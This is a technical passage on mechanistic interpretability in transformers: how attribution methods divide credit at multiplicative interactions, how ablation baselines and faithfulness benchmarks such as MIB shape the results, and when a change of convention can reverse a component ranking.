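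Gradients miss this dependence too. Let z be the model's output, aⱼ the attention score at position j, sⱼ the attention weight there, and gⱼ the rate at which z changes with that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other positions. If z is simply the head's output, each g equals the value at that position. The gradient for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Raising this score adds weight to the first position and takes the same amount from the second, so the gain and the loss cancel. The gradients for the two weights themselves are both 1, but that signal disappears at the softmax, and components that act through queries or keys get no credit.

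This problem is different from saturation, where one position has nearly all the attention. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had already corrected for saturation by replacing a query or key with its corrupted value, recomputing the softmax exactly, and multiplying the change in the attention weights by their gradients. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 0 and values of 4 and 12, setting the first score to zero changes the weights from almost (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The estimated change in the output is −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 4, which is correct, while the plain gradient gives about 0.004.

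In the self-repair example, the same correction gives −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. That is also the correct effect of removing one score, so estimating single removals more accurately can't help here.

Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate the effect of changing several scores at once. Their method, GIM, which also halves credit at products, recomputes the softmax at a higher *temperature* during the backward pass only. The temperature divides the scores, so raising it makes the weights more even. Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before. The gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, which they use, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to about 0.031 (leaving out a constant factor that applies to every score). The third position has a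 different value, so giving it more weight prevents the cancellation.

They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. To count a case, they started from the top 1% of attention weights by importance and required at least two positions with weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. The counts depend on these thresholds. Ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately, which is more direct evidence. The raised temperature also brought gradients closer to this joint effect.

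Edin and colleagues argue that the choice between estimating joint and individual effects depends on the causal question. They borrow an analogy from Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so neither seems responsible when considered separately. In their view, the joint effect is relevant if an intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect is relevant otherwise. They admit that GIM "naively" assumes all the interacting scores will change.

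Whether a credit of zero is accurate enough for an engineer depends on the planned edit. Suppose a head helps trigger a refusal by attending to two warning words with the same value vector. A credit of zero correctly predicts that blocking attention to only one of the words will have no effect, but it is badly wrong if the edit changes the query so that the head ignores both.

### Backups and counterweights

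Researchers had noticed self-repair earlier. The team that first mapped the Alice-and-Bob circuit found backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Later work on the "Hydra effect" found that other parts of a model made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to see.

Normalisation can produce a similar effect without any backup component, because removing a component usually scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified this as one source of self-repair. Methods that hold the scale factor constant do not capture it.

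In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

They prove that scores measured one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To tell them apart, they measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the OR example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed. When more than one component is removed, the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with that set.

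This ranking put a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score from the intact model. But the researcher has to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the original result to 98%, so rescaling evidently doesn't explain these backups.

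Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false version. In each model, they found one or two core neurons carrying just over half of the verdict. They then gradually moved these neurons from their normal values toward those on the paired statement, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer.

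The contributions of 68 of the 81 components changed roughly in a straight line as the core's signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal drops far enough and then rise. For 52 of them, the contribution to the right answer rose steadily. Ahmad and colleagues call these *counterweights*. Many already push against the correct answer in the intact model, and ablating the core only weakens that push. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

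For example, suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the output and a counterweight neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 1. Removing the core also removes the counterweight's response, so the output falls by 1. Someone who expected it to fall by 3 would conclude that the model had repaired 2 of the loss, although the counterweight was only responding to its input as usual. The core's direct contribution is 3 and its ablation effect is 1, and either number could serve as its credit.

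The straight-line result comes mainly from one true-or-false task. In the Alice-and-Bob circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal and their response grew as more name movers were removed.

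### What to put in a removed component's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Every ablation therefore has to replace the output with some other value, commonly zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input (*resampling*). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that always writes the same useful constant therefore matters under zero ablation but not mean ablation.

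These replacements are baselines, so they also change the size of the interaction. For a product, the synergy is the gate's change times the signal's change. Suppose the gate in the running example averages 1.8 over the dataset, the signal averages 0, and their values on some other prompt are 1 and 4:

| Replacement | Values (g′, v′) | Noising credit (g, v) | Denoising credit (g, v) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
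| Zero | (0, 0) | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 6 |
| Mean | (1.8, 0) | 0.6, 6 | 0, 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Other prompt | (1, 4) | 3, −2 | 4, −1 | −1 |

The product is a pure AND structure under zero ablation and almost additive under mean ablation. With the other prompt, the synergy is negative, as in an OR structure. So whether two components seem to need or replace each other can depend on the values used for ablation as well as the model.

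Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The interaction is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance the rest of the model moves, and a measure of how curved the function is. In six heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the clean value and the replacement.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation move components by arbitrary distances. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false version. The midpoint is 4, so the neuron signals "true" by being 1 above it and "false" by being 1 below. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 4 below, so it signals "false" four times as strongly as it would on an actual false statement, when the ablation was meant to remove the signal. Setting it to a mean of 3.8 would leave it much closer to neutral for this pair, but not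 necessarily for others.

The choice of replacement values also matters when testing whole circuits. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit's components and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better partly because they remove components that oppose the answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by resampling and then tested them with mean ablation. On a task about Python documentation, accuracy in this test was 0.92 for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.00 for one of the same size in Llama-3.2-3B. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished or reversed under zero ablation.

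One argument for resampling is that a value from a real prompt keeps the model closer to states it normally reaches. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also mentions *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts because a researcher can choose what to vary. Replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that identify the person, but not those that only recognise that the answer should be a country.

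Noising and denoising also disagree less when the prompts are more similar, because the components' activations change less. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the Alice-and-Bob prompts instead of using three new ones, the rank correlation between noising and denoising rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But under noising, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second. The swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so corrupting a head that helps detect repetition changes very little.

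## Do tests of faithfulness favour one convention?

Researchers also use ablation to grade attributions. *Faithfulness* is how well attributions predict what happens when someone removes components or keeps only some of them. If one convention for products were consistently more faithful than the others, that would be a practical reason to prefer it, even though the function doesn't determine the shares.

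### What the tests measure

The simplest test removes one token at a time (leave-one-out ablation) and measures how well the resulting changes in the output correlate with the tokens' attributions.

A *deletion curve* tracks the output as tokens are removed cumulatively, starting with the highest attribution. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Researchers often repeat the procedure starting with the lowest attribution, and then the output should stay high for as long as possible. An *insertion curve* tracks the output as tokens are added to an empty input, highest attribution first, so it passes through the same states as the lowest-first deletion curve in reverse.

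*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* summarise the two deletion curves. Edin and colleagues define comprehensiveness for an input with N tokens as

(1/N) × Σᵢ [F(x) − F(x without its i highest-ranked tokens)] / F(x)

and want it to be high. Sufficiency is the same average with the i lowest-ranked tokens removed, and it should be low.

The earlier output g × v + z shows how these tests treat a product. With g = 2, v = 3 and z = 4, the output is 10. Removing g, v or z alone, by replacing it with zero, lowers the output by 6, 6 or 4 respectively.

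| Rule | Scores for g, v, z | Correlation with leave-one-out | Average output, highest removed first (lower is better) | Average output, lowest removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6, 6, 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Even split | 3, 3, 4 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| All-to-signal | 0, 6, 4 | −0.19 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Each rule does best on one test. Gradient × input matches leave-one-out exactly because both count the product twice. All-to-signal does best when removal starts with the highest scores, because it removes one factor, then z, and leaves until last the other factor, which no longer affects the output. The even split does best when removal starts with the lowest scores, because it removes both factors before z.

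The curves depend only on the order of the attribution scores, so doubling every score would not change them. If the output were g × v alone, swapping the two factors in the ranking would not change either curve, because removing either factor reduces the output to zero. A deletion test can therefore detect how a product's credit is split only if the split changes how the factors rank against other components.

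### Frozen attention and the even split in BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, with AttnLRP, which splits credit for products evenly. The tests used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The SST dataset contains single sentences, and the IMDB dataset contains full reviews. In the table, "difference" is the lowest-first curve score minus the highest-first one, so higher is better.

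| Dataset | Ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out | Lowest first | Highest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

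On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP does better on the difference between the two curves. CP-LRP has the better curve when the lowest scores go first, and AttnLRP does when the highest go first. On IMDB, the correlations with leave-one-out are almost equal, and CP-LRP does better on the curves.

Leave-one-out correlates perfectly with itself by definition, yet it does worse than both propagation methods on the difference. This is plausible if several words in a review express the same opinion, because leave-one-out underrates components that can replace each other. On IMDB, part of the gap may also arise because the curves remove blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores come from removing single tokens.

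You and colleagues then applied frozen attention in some layers and kept AttnLRP's rules in the rest. On SST, freezing only the first six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while freezing only the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for freezing all twelve. The best difference between the curves, 0.98, also came from a mix of the two conventions, with attention frozen in every layer except the first.

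Small changes had large effects on the curves. Freezing only layer 4 gave a difference between the curves of 0.78, and freezing only layer 12 gave 0.91, so AttnLRP's overall lead of 0.04 on SST is too small to be much reason to prefer it. On IMDB, freezing the last two layers moved the tests in opposite directions, lowering the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.25 to 0.20 and raising the difference between the curves from 6.36 to 6.67.

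You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to its softmax rule. The rule relies on the gradient at the actual scores, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely. The results on SST fit this explanation, but CP-LRP both avoids the softmax and gives the value all the credit that AttnLRP would share with the attention weight. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also doesn't test gated MLPs, because BERT has none.

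### Checking attributions against grammar

Some tests skip ablation and compare attributions with an answer that people already know. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The right choice depends on the subject, so the attributions should point to it. One measure is how often a subject token is among the two highest-ranked tokens:

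| Model | All-to-signal in attention | Even split (AttnLRP) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BERT-large | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The even split does better on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and the paper does not explain why. The same caveat about softmax applies.

This test also has a weakness that ablation tests don't. If a model gets the verb right by using a word other than the subject, an attribution that correctly reports this loses points. The paper also reports results on a stricter measure, which requires positive credit for the subject and zero or negative credit for every other token. Most methods did worse than random scores on that measure, and the paper concludes that the requirement was inappropriate.

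### What dividing by 2 contributes

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, makes three changes to ordinary gradients. It divides by 2 at products, holds the normalisation scale constant, and raises the softmax temperature. They removed each change in turn and measured faithfulness on input tokens, replacing removed tokens with the embedding of a space. The results for Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, were:

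| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Without division by 2 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Without raised temperature | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Removing the division reduces faithfulness the most, and the result isn't specific to Gemma. Edin and colleagues ran this study on five models and six datasets, and both measures got worse without the division in all 30 combinations. This is strong evidence against leaving products double-counted when the other two changes are in place.

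The measures ignore overall scale, so dividing by 2 must affect the results by changing how the tokens rank. Without the division, tokens whose routes to the output cross many products rank too high.

In this study, Edin and colleagues didn't compare GIM's even split with any other way of dividing the same total, such as giving all the credit to the signal, which would also stop the double count. They also removed the division from all three kinds of product at once (attention weight and value, query and key, gate and signal), so the result doesn't show which of them matters. GIM is mainly a method for finding circuits, but they ran this study on tokens because that takes less computation, and they expected the gains to carry over to circuits.

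They also started from plain gradients and added the changes one at a time. On the same model and dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.09 with plain gradients and 0.44 with only the division added. Neither of the other two changes raised it when added alone (0.08 and 0.09). Across all 30 combinations, adding only the division raised comprehensiveness in 22, lowered it in 6 and left it the same in 2.

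The credit for GIM's improvement is also hard to divide, because its three changes depend on one another, much as the factors of a product do. The full method gains 0.50 over plain gradients. Removing the division eliminates the whole gain, but adding it alone gains only 0.35. The losses from removing each change separately add up to 0.78, while the gains from adding each one separately add up to 0.34.

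### Two scores for circuits

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB) grades circuits instead of token attributions. A method ranks the model's components or the edges between them. The benchmark then keeps the top part of the ranking, replaces everything else with values from a paired prompt, and measures the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. For a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model, faithfulness is

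f(k) = (margin of the circuit − margin with everything replaced) / (margin of the full model − margin with everything replaced)

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means its margin equals the full model's. MIB computes f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarises the resulting curve with two measures. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

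CPR and CMD differ in how they treat components that lower the right answer's margin. Suppose one component adds 10 to the margin and another subtracts 4, for a total of 6. A circuit with only the first has a faithfulness of 10/6 = 1.67. The excess over 1 raises the circuit's CPR, but CMD counts it as an error of 0.67. The usual procedure for CMD also ranks components by the absolute size of their attributions, so components that strongly lower the margin enter the circuit early.

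Edin and colleagues tested GIM on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were Alice-and-Bob sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. They did not run every task on every model. GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path, and 0.93 for EAP, which uses one plain gradient. GIM beat EAP-IG in all 11 combinations of model and task. GIM and EAP-IG both averaged 0.07 on CMD.

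A CPR of 2.13 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' margins exceeded the fully replaced model's by about twice as much as the original model's margin did. GIM is evidently good at leaving out components that oppose the right answer. Edin and colleagues suggest that this explains its lead, since CMD ignores the sign of the attributions. They object to CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component will include it in the circuit and score worse.

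*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, recommends choosing between the scores by purpose. It says CPR may be more useful for finding circuits that make the model do well on a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* ran a relevance-based method on the same benchmark. Its version of RelP freezes attention and halves the credit at gated MLPs. Combining its results for Llama 3.1 with those of Edin and colleagues gives these averages over five tasks:

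| Method | Treatment of products | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | plain gradient, double-counted | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| RelP | attention frozen, MLP gates halved | 0.08 | not reported |
| EAP-IG | gradient averaged along a path | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| GIM | all three products halved | 0.11 | 1.66 |

CPR and CMD rank the three methods that have both scores in opposite orders. The differences in CMD are small (a random ranking gets about 0.74), so CMD probably barely distinguishes between the conventions on this model. Judged by CPR alone, halving looks far better than double counting, but CMD doesn't support that conclusion.

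The choice of method seemed to matter more at a finer scale. In tests on verb agreement, the same paper scored individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, while integrated gradients needed more. However, the paper tested the variant of integrated gradients that blends activations, which can double-count a product of separate components. The two methods also treat attention and normalisation differently, so the result doesn't establish that halving is why RelP needed fewer neurons.

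### A winner without a splitting rule

The method at the top of MIB's leaderboard in September 2026 doesn't divide products at all. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give every component a score and train the scores directly. Each training step works as follows:

1. It draws a random number k, the size of the circuit to be tested.
2. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
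3. It blends each component's normal value with its value on the paired prompt, using these weights.
4. It adjusts the scores so that the blended model does better at giving the original answer.

The attribution method MAttr averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. It also beat GIM, AttnLRP and integrated gradients in its developers' own comparison on the public test set.

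MAttr starts close to integrated gradients, a familiar convention. Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step, its scores match a form of integrated gradients on average, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Further training changes the scores to reduce the loss. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any method satisfying completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising for the task directly, as MAttr does.

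Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR, the score on which their method excels. Because nothing limits the margin, a very high CPR at some circuit sizes can make up for poor circuits at others. CPR also weights each range of sizes by its width on a linear scale, so about 80% of the score comes from circuits that keep more than a fifth of the model. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because the curve must reach 1 once the circuit contains the whole model. MAttr also does well on a measure they add to address these problems, which counts how often the circuit scores the right answer higher and gives small circuits much more weight.

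In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ran several other tests on MAttr's published circuits. Across MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, the circuits' CMD averaged about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.75 for a random ranking. JuntaLearner, the researchers' own method, averaged about 0.24. Most of MAttr's lead over JuntaLearner on CPR came from overshoot.

### Can a benchmark choose the convention?

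People use attributions to predict what interventions will do, so one can argue that the convention that predicts them better is the one to use in practice, whatever the axioms say. This argument is reasonable when the intervention is fixed in advance. Dividing by 2 made GIM better at predicting the effects of cumulative token removal in every combination tested, so someone who plans to remove tokens cumulatively should probably divide by 2.

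Each test has a built-in answer to how credit should be divided. Leave-one-out correlation uses the effects of single removals as ground truth, so on a simple product it favours double counting. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top components, while MIB's scores measure the effect of keeping only those components. The two can disagree when components form AND or OR structures.

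Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this difference on three models and five tasks. Besides faithfulness, they computed *kill*, the damage from replacing the circuit itself while everything else runs normally, and *net*, which is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. MAttr, which trains by replacing everything outside the circuit, beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in 8 of 15 cases. JuntaLearner, which trains by replacing the circuit, did better on kill in 12 cases and on net in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives, since each method does best at the kind of intervention used to train it.

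Methods that nobody trains on these scores can trade places too. EAP-IG beat EAP easily on MIB's CPR, 1.56 to 0.93. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, which ranked attention heads instead of edges and gave more weight to small circuits, EAP came out ahead on all three measures:

| Ranking of heads | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, by signed score | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, by signed score | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
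| EAP, by absolute size | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, by absolute size | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Whether heads were ranked by signed score or by absolute size affected kill and faithfulness more than whether the gradient was averaged along a path. Researchers comparing methods on a benchmark can easily credit one design choice with an advantage that comes from another.

Direct comparisons between the even split and the all-to-signal rule are rarer, and their results vary with the architecture. All-to-signal did better in early tests on LSTMs, and the even split did better on Mamba's gate. In transformers, You and colleagues found that results changed with the layer. Similarly, Edin and colleagues found that GIM was clearly more faithful than EAP-IG in the early layers but slightly less so in the middle and late ones. Looking for a single convention for the whole network may be a mistake.

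The tests are better at ruling out conventions for a particular use. On Qwen3 1.7B, for example, EAP-IG's signed ranking matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, meaning that removing the heads it ranked highest damaged the model's other tasks more, on average, than the task under study. An engineer who wants to disable one behaviour and keep the rest would see this problem in the net score, but not in kill or either of MIB's scores.

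## When can a change of convention reverse a ranking?

Even if no single convention suits every network and use, an analyst can still check whether the choice matters for the components being compared. For two components, this depends on only three numbers.

Call the components A and B, their main effects a and b, and their synergy s. A convention gives A a fraction λ of the synergy and gives B the rest, so A's credit is a + λs and B's is b + (1 − λ)s. A therefore leads B by

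a − b + (2λ − 1)s

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the factor 2λ − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so A's lead ranges from a − b − |s| to a − b + |s|. The ranking holds for every λ only if |a − b| is greater than |s|. Otherwise, some division of the synergy produces a tie or a *ranking reversal*, where two conventions disagree about which component contributed more.

An even split gives A and B half of the synergy s each, so A's lead is a − b. Removing A alone gives an effect of a + s and removing B alone gives b + s, which is the same difference. With only two components, main effects, single removals and even splits therefore produce the same ranking, and only a rule that favours one component can reverse it.

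### A toy refusal circuit

Here is an invented illustration with zero baselines. Component A detects a harmful request, component B writes the refusal, and both write to the same gated MLP:

| Component | Adds to the gate | Adds to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| A (detects the request) | 4 | 1 |
| B (writes the refusal) | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

A change of convention can reverse a ranking when the interaction is larger than the gap between the main effects. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the product of two factors, A and B, which have baselines of 0 and 1. If A rises to 4 and B to 5, the output rises from 0 to 20. Changing A alone would produce 4 × 1 = 4, and changing B alone would produce 0 × 5 = 0. The remaining 16 units are synergy, which appears only when both change. A leads by 4 in main effects, so the ranking depends on how the convention divides the 16. An equal split puts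 A ahead, 12 to 8, but assigning all the synergy to B puts B ahead, 16 to 4.

An even split gives 10 units to the gate and 10 to the signal. A supplied the whole gate and a fifth of the signal, so A gets 12 and B gets 8. The all-to-signal rule gives all 20 units to the signal, so A gets 4 and B gets 16.

| Rule | A's share of the synergy | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-signal | 0 | 4 | 16 |
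| (tie) | 3/8 | 10 | 10 |
| Even split | 1/2 | 12 | 8 |
| All-to-gate | 1 | 20 | 0 |

An analyst using the even split would name the detector as the main contributor to the refusal, while one using the all-to-signal rule would name the writer. They would still agree on the result of every experiment on the circuit, for instance that removing A eliminates all 20 units and removing B eliminates 16.

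Detectors in real models can be just as easy to overlook. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found an attention head in Qwen3-8B that appears to help trigger refusals but ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by its direct contribution to the output.

The ranking doesn't always depend on how the synergy is divided. If A added 4 to the signal and B added only 1, the output would still be 20, but A's main effect would be 16 and the synergy only 4, so A would rank first under every division.

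### A gate that always leads

Suppose a gate moves from a baseline of 0.1 to 0.9 while its signal moves from 4 to 5. The output rises from 0.4 to 4.5, a change of 4.1. Opening the gate alone adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, raising the signal alone adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the synergy is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The main effects differ by 3.1, which is more than the synergy, so the gate gets more credit however the synergy is divided. Its credit is between 3.2 and 4.0, and the signal's is between 0.1 and 0.9.

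For the two factors of a product, we can write the condition in terms of the baselines. Dividing |a − b| > |s| by the size of the synergy gives

|v′/(v − v′) − g′/(g − g′)| > 1

Each fraction is a factor's baseline divided by its change. The fraction is 4 for the signal and 0.125 for the gate, a difference of 3.875, so a change of convention can't reverse the ranking. In general, a factor keeps its lead when it changed a lot relative to its baseline and the other factor changed little relative to its own.

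With zero baselines, both fractions are zero, so the whole output of 4.5 is synergy, and any rule other than an even split determines the ranking by itself. Two components that each supply one factor have no main effects in this case, though a component that writes to both factors can still have one, as A did in the refusal circuit.

### Rules outside the range

The condition assumes that each component gets credit for its own main effect, but the all-to-signal rule can give the gate no credit even for that. In the last example, the rule treats the gate as a constant 0.9. The signal gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the gate gets nothing, although opening the gate added 3.2 while the signal was still at its baseline. Giving the gate zero credit would correspond to λ = −4. The gate ranks first however the synergy is shared, but not under a rule that ignores the gate's movement.

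Negative contributions can cause the same problem when the baselines are zero. Let A add 4 to the gate and 3 to the signal, and let B add −1 and 4, so that B partly closes the gate. The output is 3 × 7 = 21. The main effects are 12 and −4, and the synergy is 13, so A's lead of 16 passes the test. Yet the all-to-signal rule ranks B first, giving it 3 × 4 = 12 and A 3 × 3 = 9. This happens because the synergy is the sum of two cross terms, 16 and −3. The rule gives B the 16, which is more than the whole synergy, and gives A the −3.

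Integrated gradients can also fall outside the range. For x²y − xy² at x = y = 1, with zero baselines, the output, both main effects and the synergy are all zero, so there is nothing to share. Integrated gradients still gives x a credit of 1/3 and y −1/3, because it divides the two terms differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explicitly exclude methods that use a model's internal structure from their framework, and most propagation rules are methods of this kind. An analyst who plans to use a propagation rule should calculate its ranking directly as well as test the range.

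### Many components

In a larger model, any set of components can have a synergy, and a convention has to divide each synergy among the components in that set. The Harsanyi set contains every allocation that can result from doing this without negative shares. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces it to work in the 1970s by Valery Vasil'ev, published in Russian, and independently by Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and Sorensen, who called it the *selectope*.

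The selectope is named after selectors, each of which assigns every synergy entirely to one of that synergy's members. It consists of the attributions from all possible selectors and every weighted average of them (*On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games*, 2019). According to *The selectope for cooperative games* (Derks, Haller and Peters, 2000), this broad set includes weighted versions of the Shapley value and all rules that switch components on in a random order, whatever the probabilities of the orders.

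A's lead over B is a weighted sum of synergies, so it is smallest at one of the selectors. We can find that selector by taking each synergy separately and assigning it in the way that is worst for A:

| Members of the synergy | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with or without others | all to B | all to A |
| A but not B | all to another member | all to A |
| B but not A | all to B | all to another member |

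A's smallest possible lead is therefore the difference in main effects, minus

- the absolute size of every synergy that involves both A and B,
- the absolute size of every negative synergy that involves A but not B, and
- every positive synergy that involves B but not A.

If the result is above zero, A leads B under every rule in the set. With two components, this is the earlier condition.

A component's rank can depend on the convention even if the component isn't part of any synergy. In the earlier output g × v + z, with g = 2, v = 3 and z = 4, z always gets a credit of 4. But g can get from 0 to 6, depending on how the convention splits the synergy between g and v, so z can be anywhere from 4 ahead of g to 2 behind it.

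Like the exact interaction indices, the bound requires running the model with every possible set of components switched on. This takes 32,768 runs for 15 components and would take about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

If no synergy is negative, there is a much cheaper method. Each component's credit then ranges from its main effect to the loss from removing it, so A is safely ahead of B if A's main effect exceeds the loss from removing B. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, calculated such ranges for a model that predicts the prices of 807 mobile phones. They divided the variance of the predictions among the phones' features:

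| Feature | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.300 | 0.633 |
| Storage | 0.160 | 0.439 |
| Battery | 0.059 | 0.267 |
| Main camera | 0.045 | 0.089 |

They derived the ranges from the *core*, the allocations that give every group of features at least what it would produce alone. Dehez explains that the core and the Harsanyi set coincide when no synergy among two or more components is negative, as was the case here. Customer rating therefore ranks above battery and camera under every rule in the set. Storage can rank above customer rating, because rating's main effect is 0.140 higher than storage's, which is less than the synergy of 0.186 between just those two features.

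### Rules that treat components alike

The Harsanyi set includes rules that few people would use, such as one that gives one synergy entirely to A and a similar one entirely to B. An analyst might consider only rules that treat all components alike. With two components, all such rules give the same ranking, but with three or more, the rankings can differ.

A change of convention can reverse a ranking because a component's effect may depend on how many others are already on. Main effects measure what it adds when all the others are off, and single removals when all the others are on. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every group size. The *Banzhaf index*, another rule from game theory, gives equal weight to every group, so middling sizes count for more because most groups are of middling size. In a three-player example from *Dimensions of Power* (2026), the Banzhaf index gives the second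 player to join twice the weight of the first or the third.

*Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) gives the matching condition for voting. A voter's count at each group size is the number of winning groups of that size that would lose without that voter. If one voter's count is at least as high as another's at every size, every index of this family ranks that voter at least as high. If the order changes between sizes, some indices rank the two voters one way and some the other. One example is a legislature of 101 senators and 150 representatives where bills need a majority in both houses. Representatives have the higher count at the two smallest sizes of winning group and senators at all the larger ones, so which of them ranks higher depends on the index.

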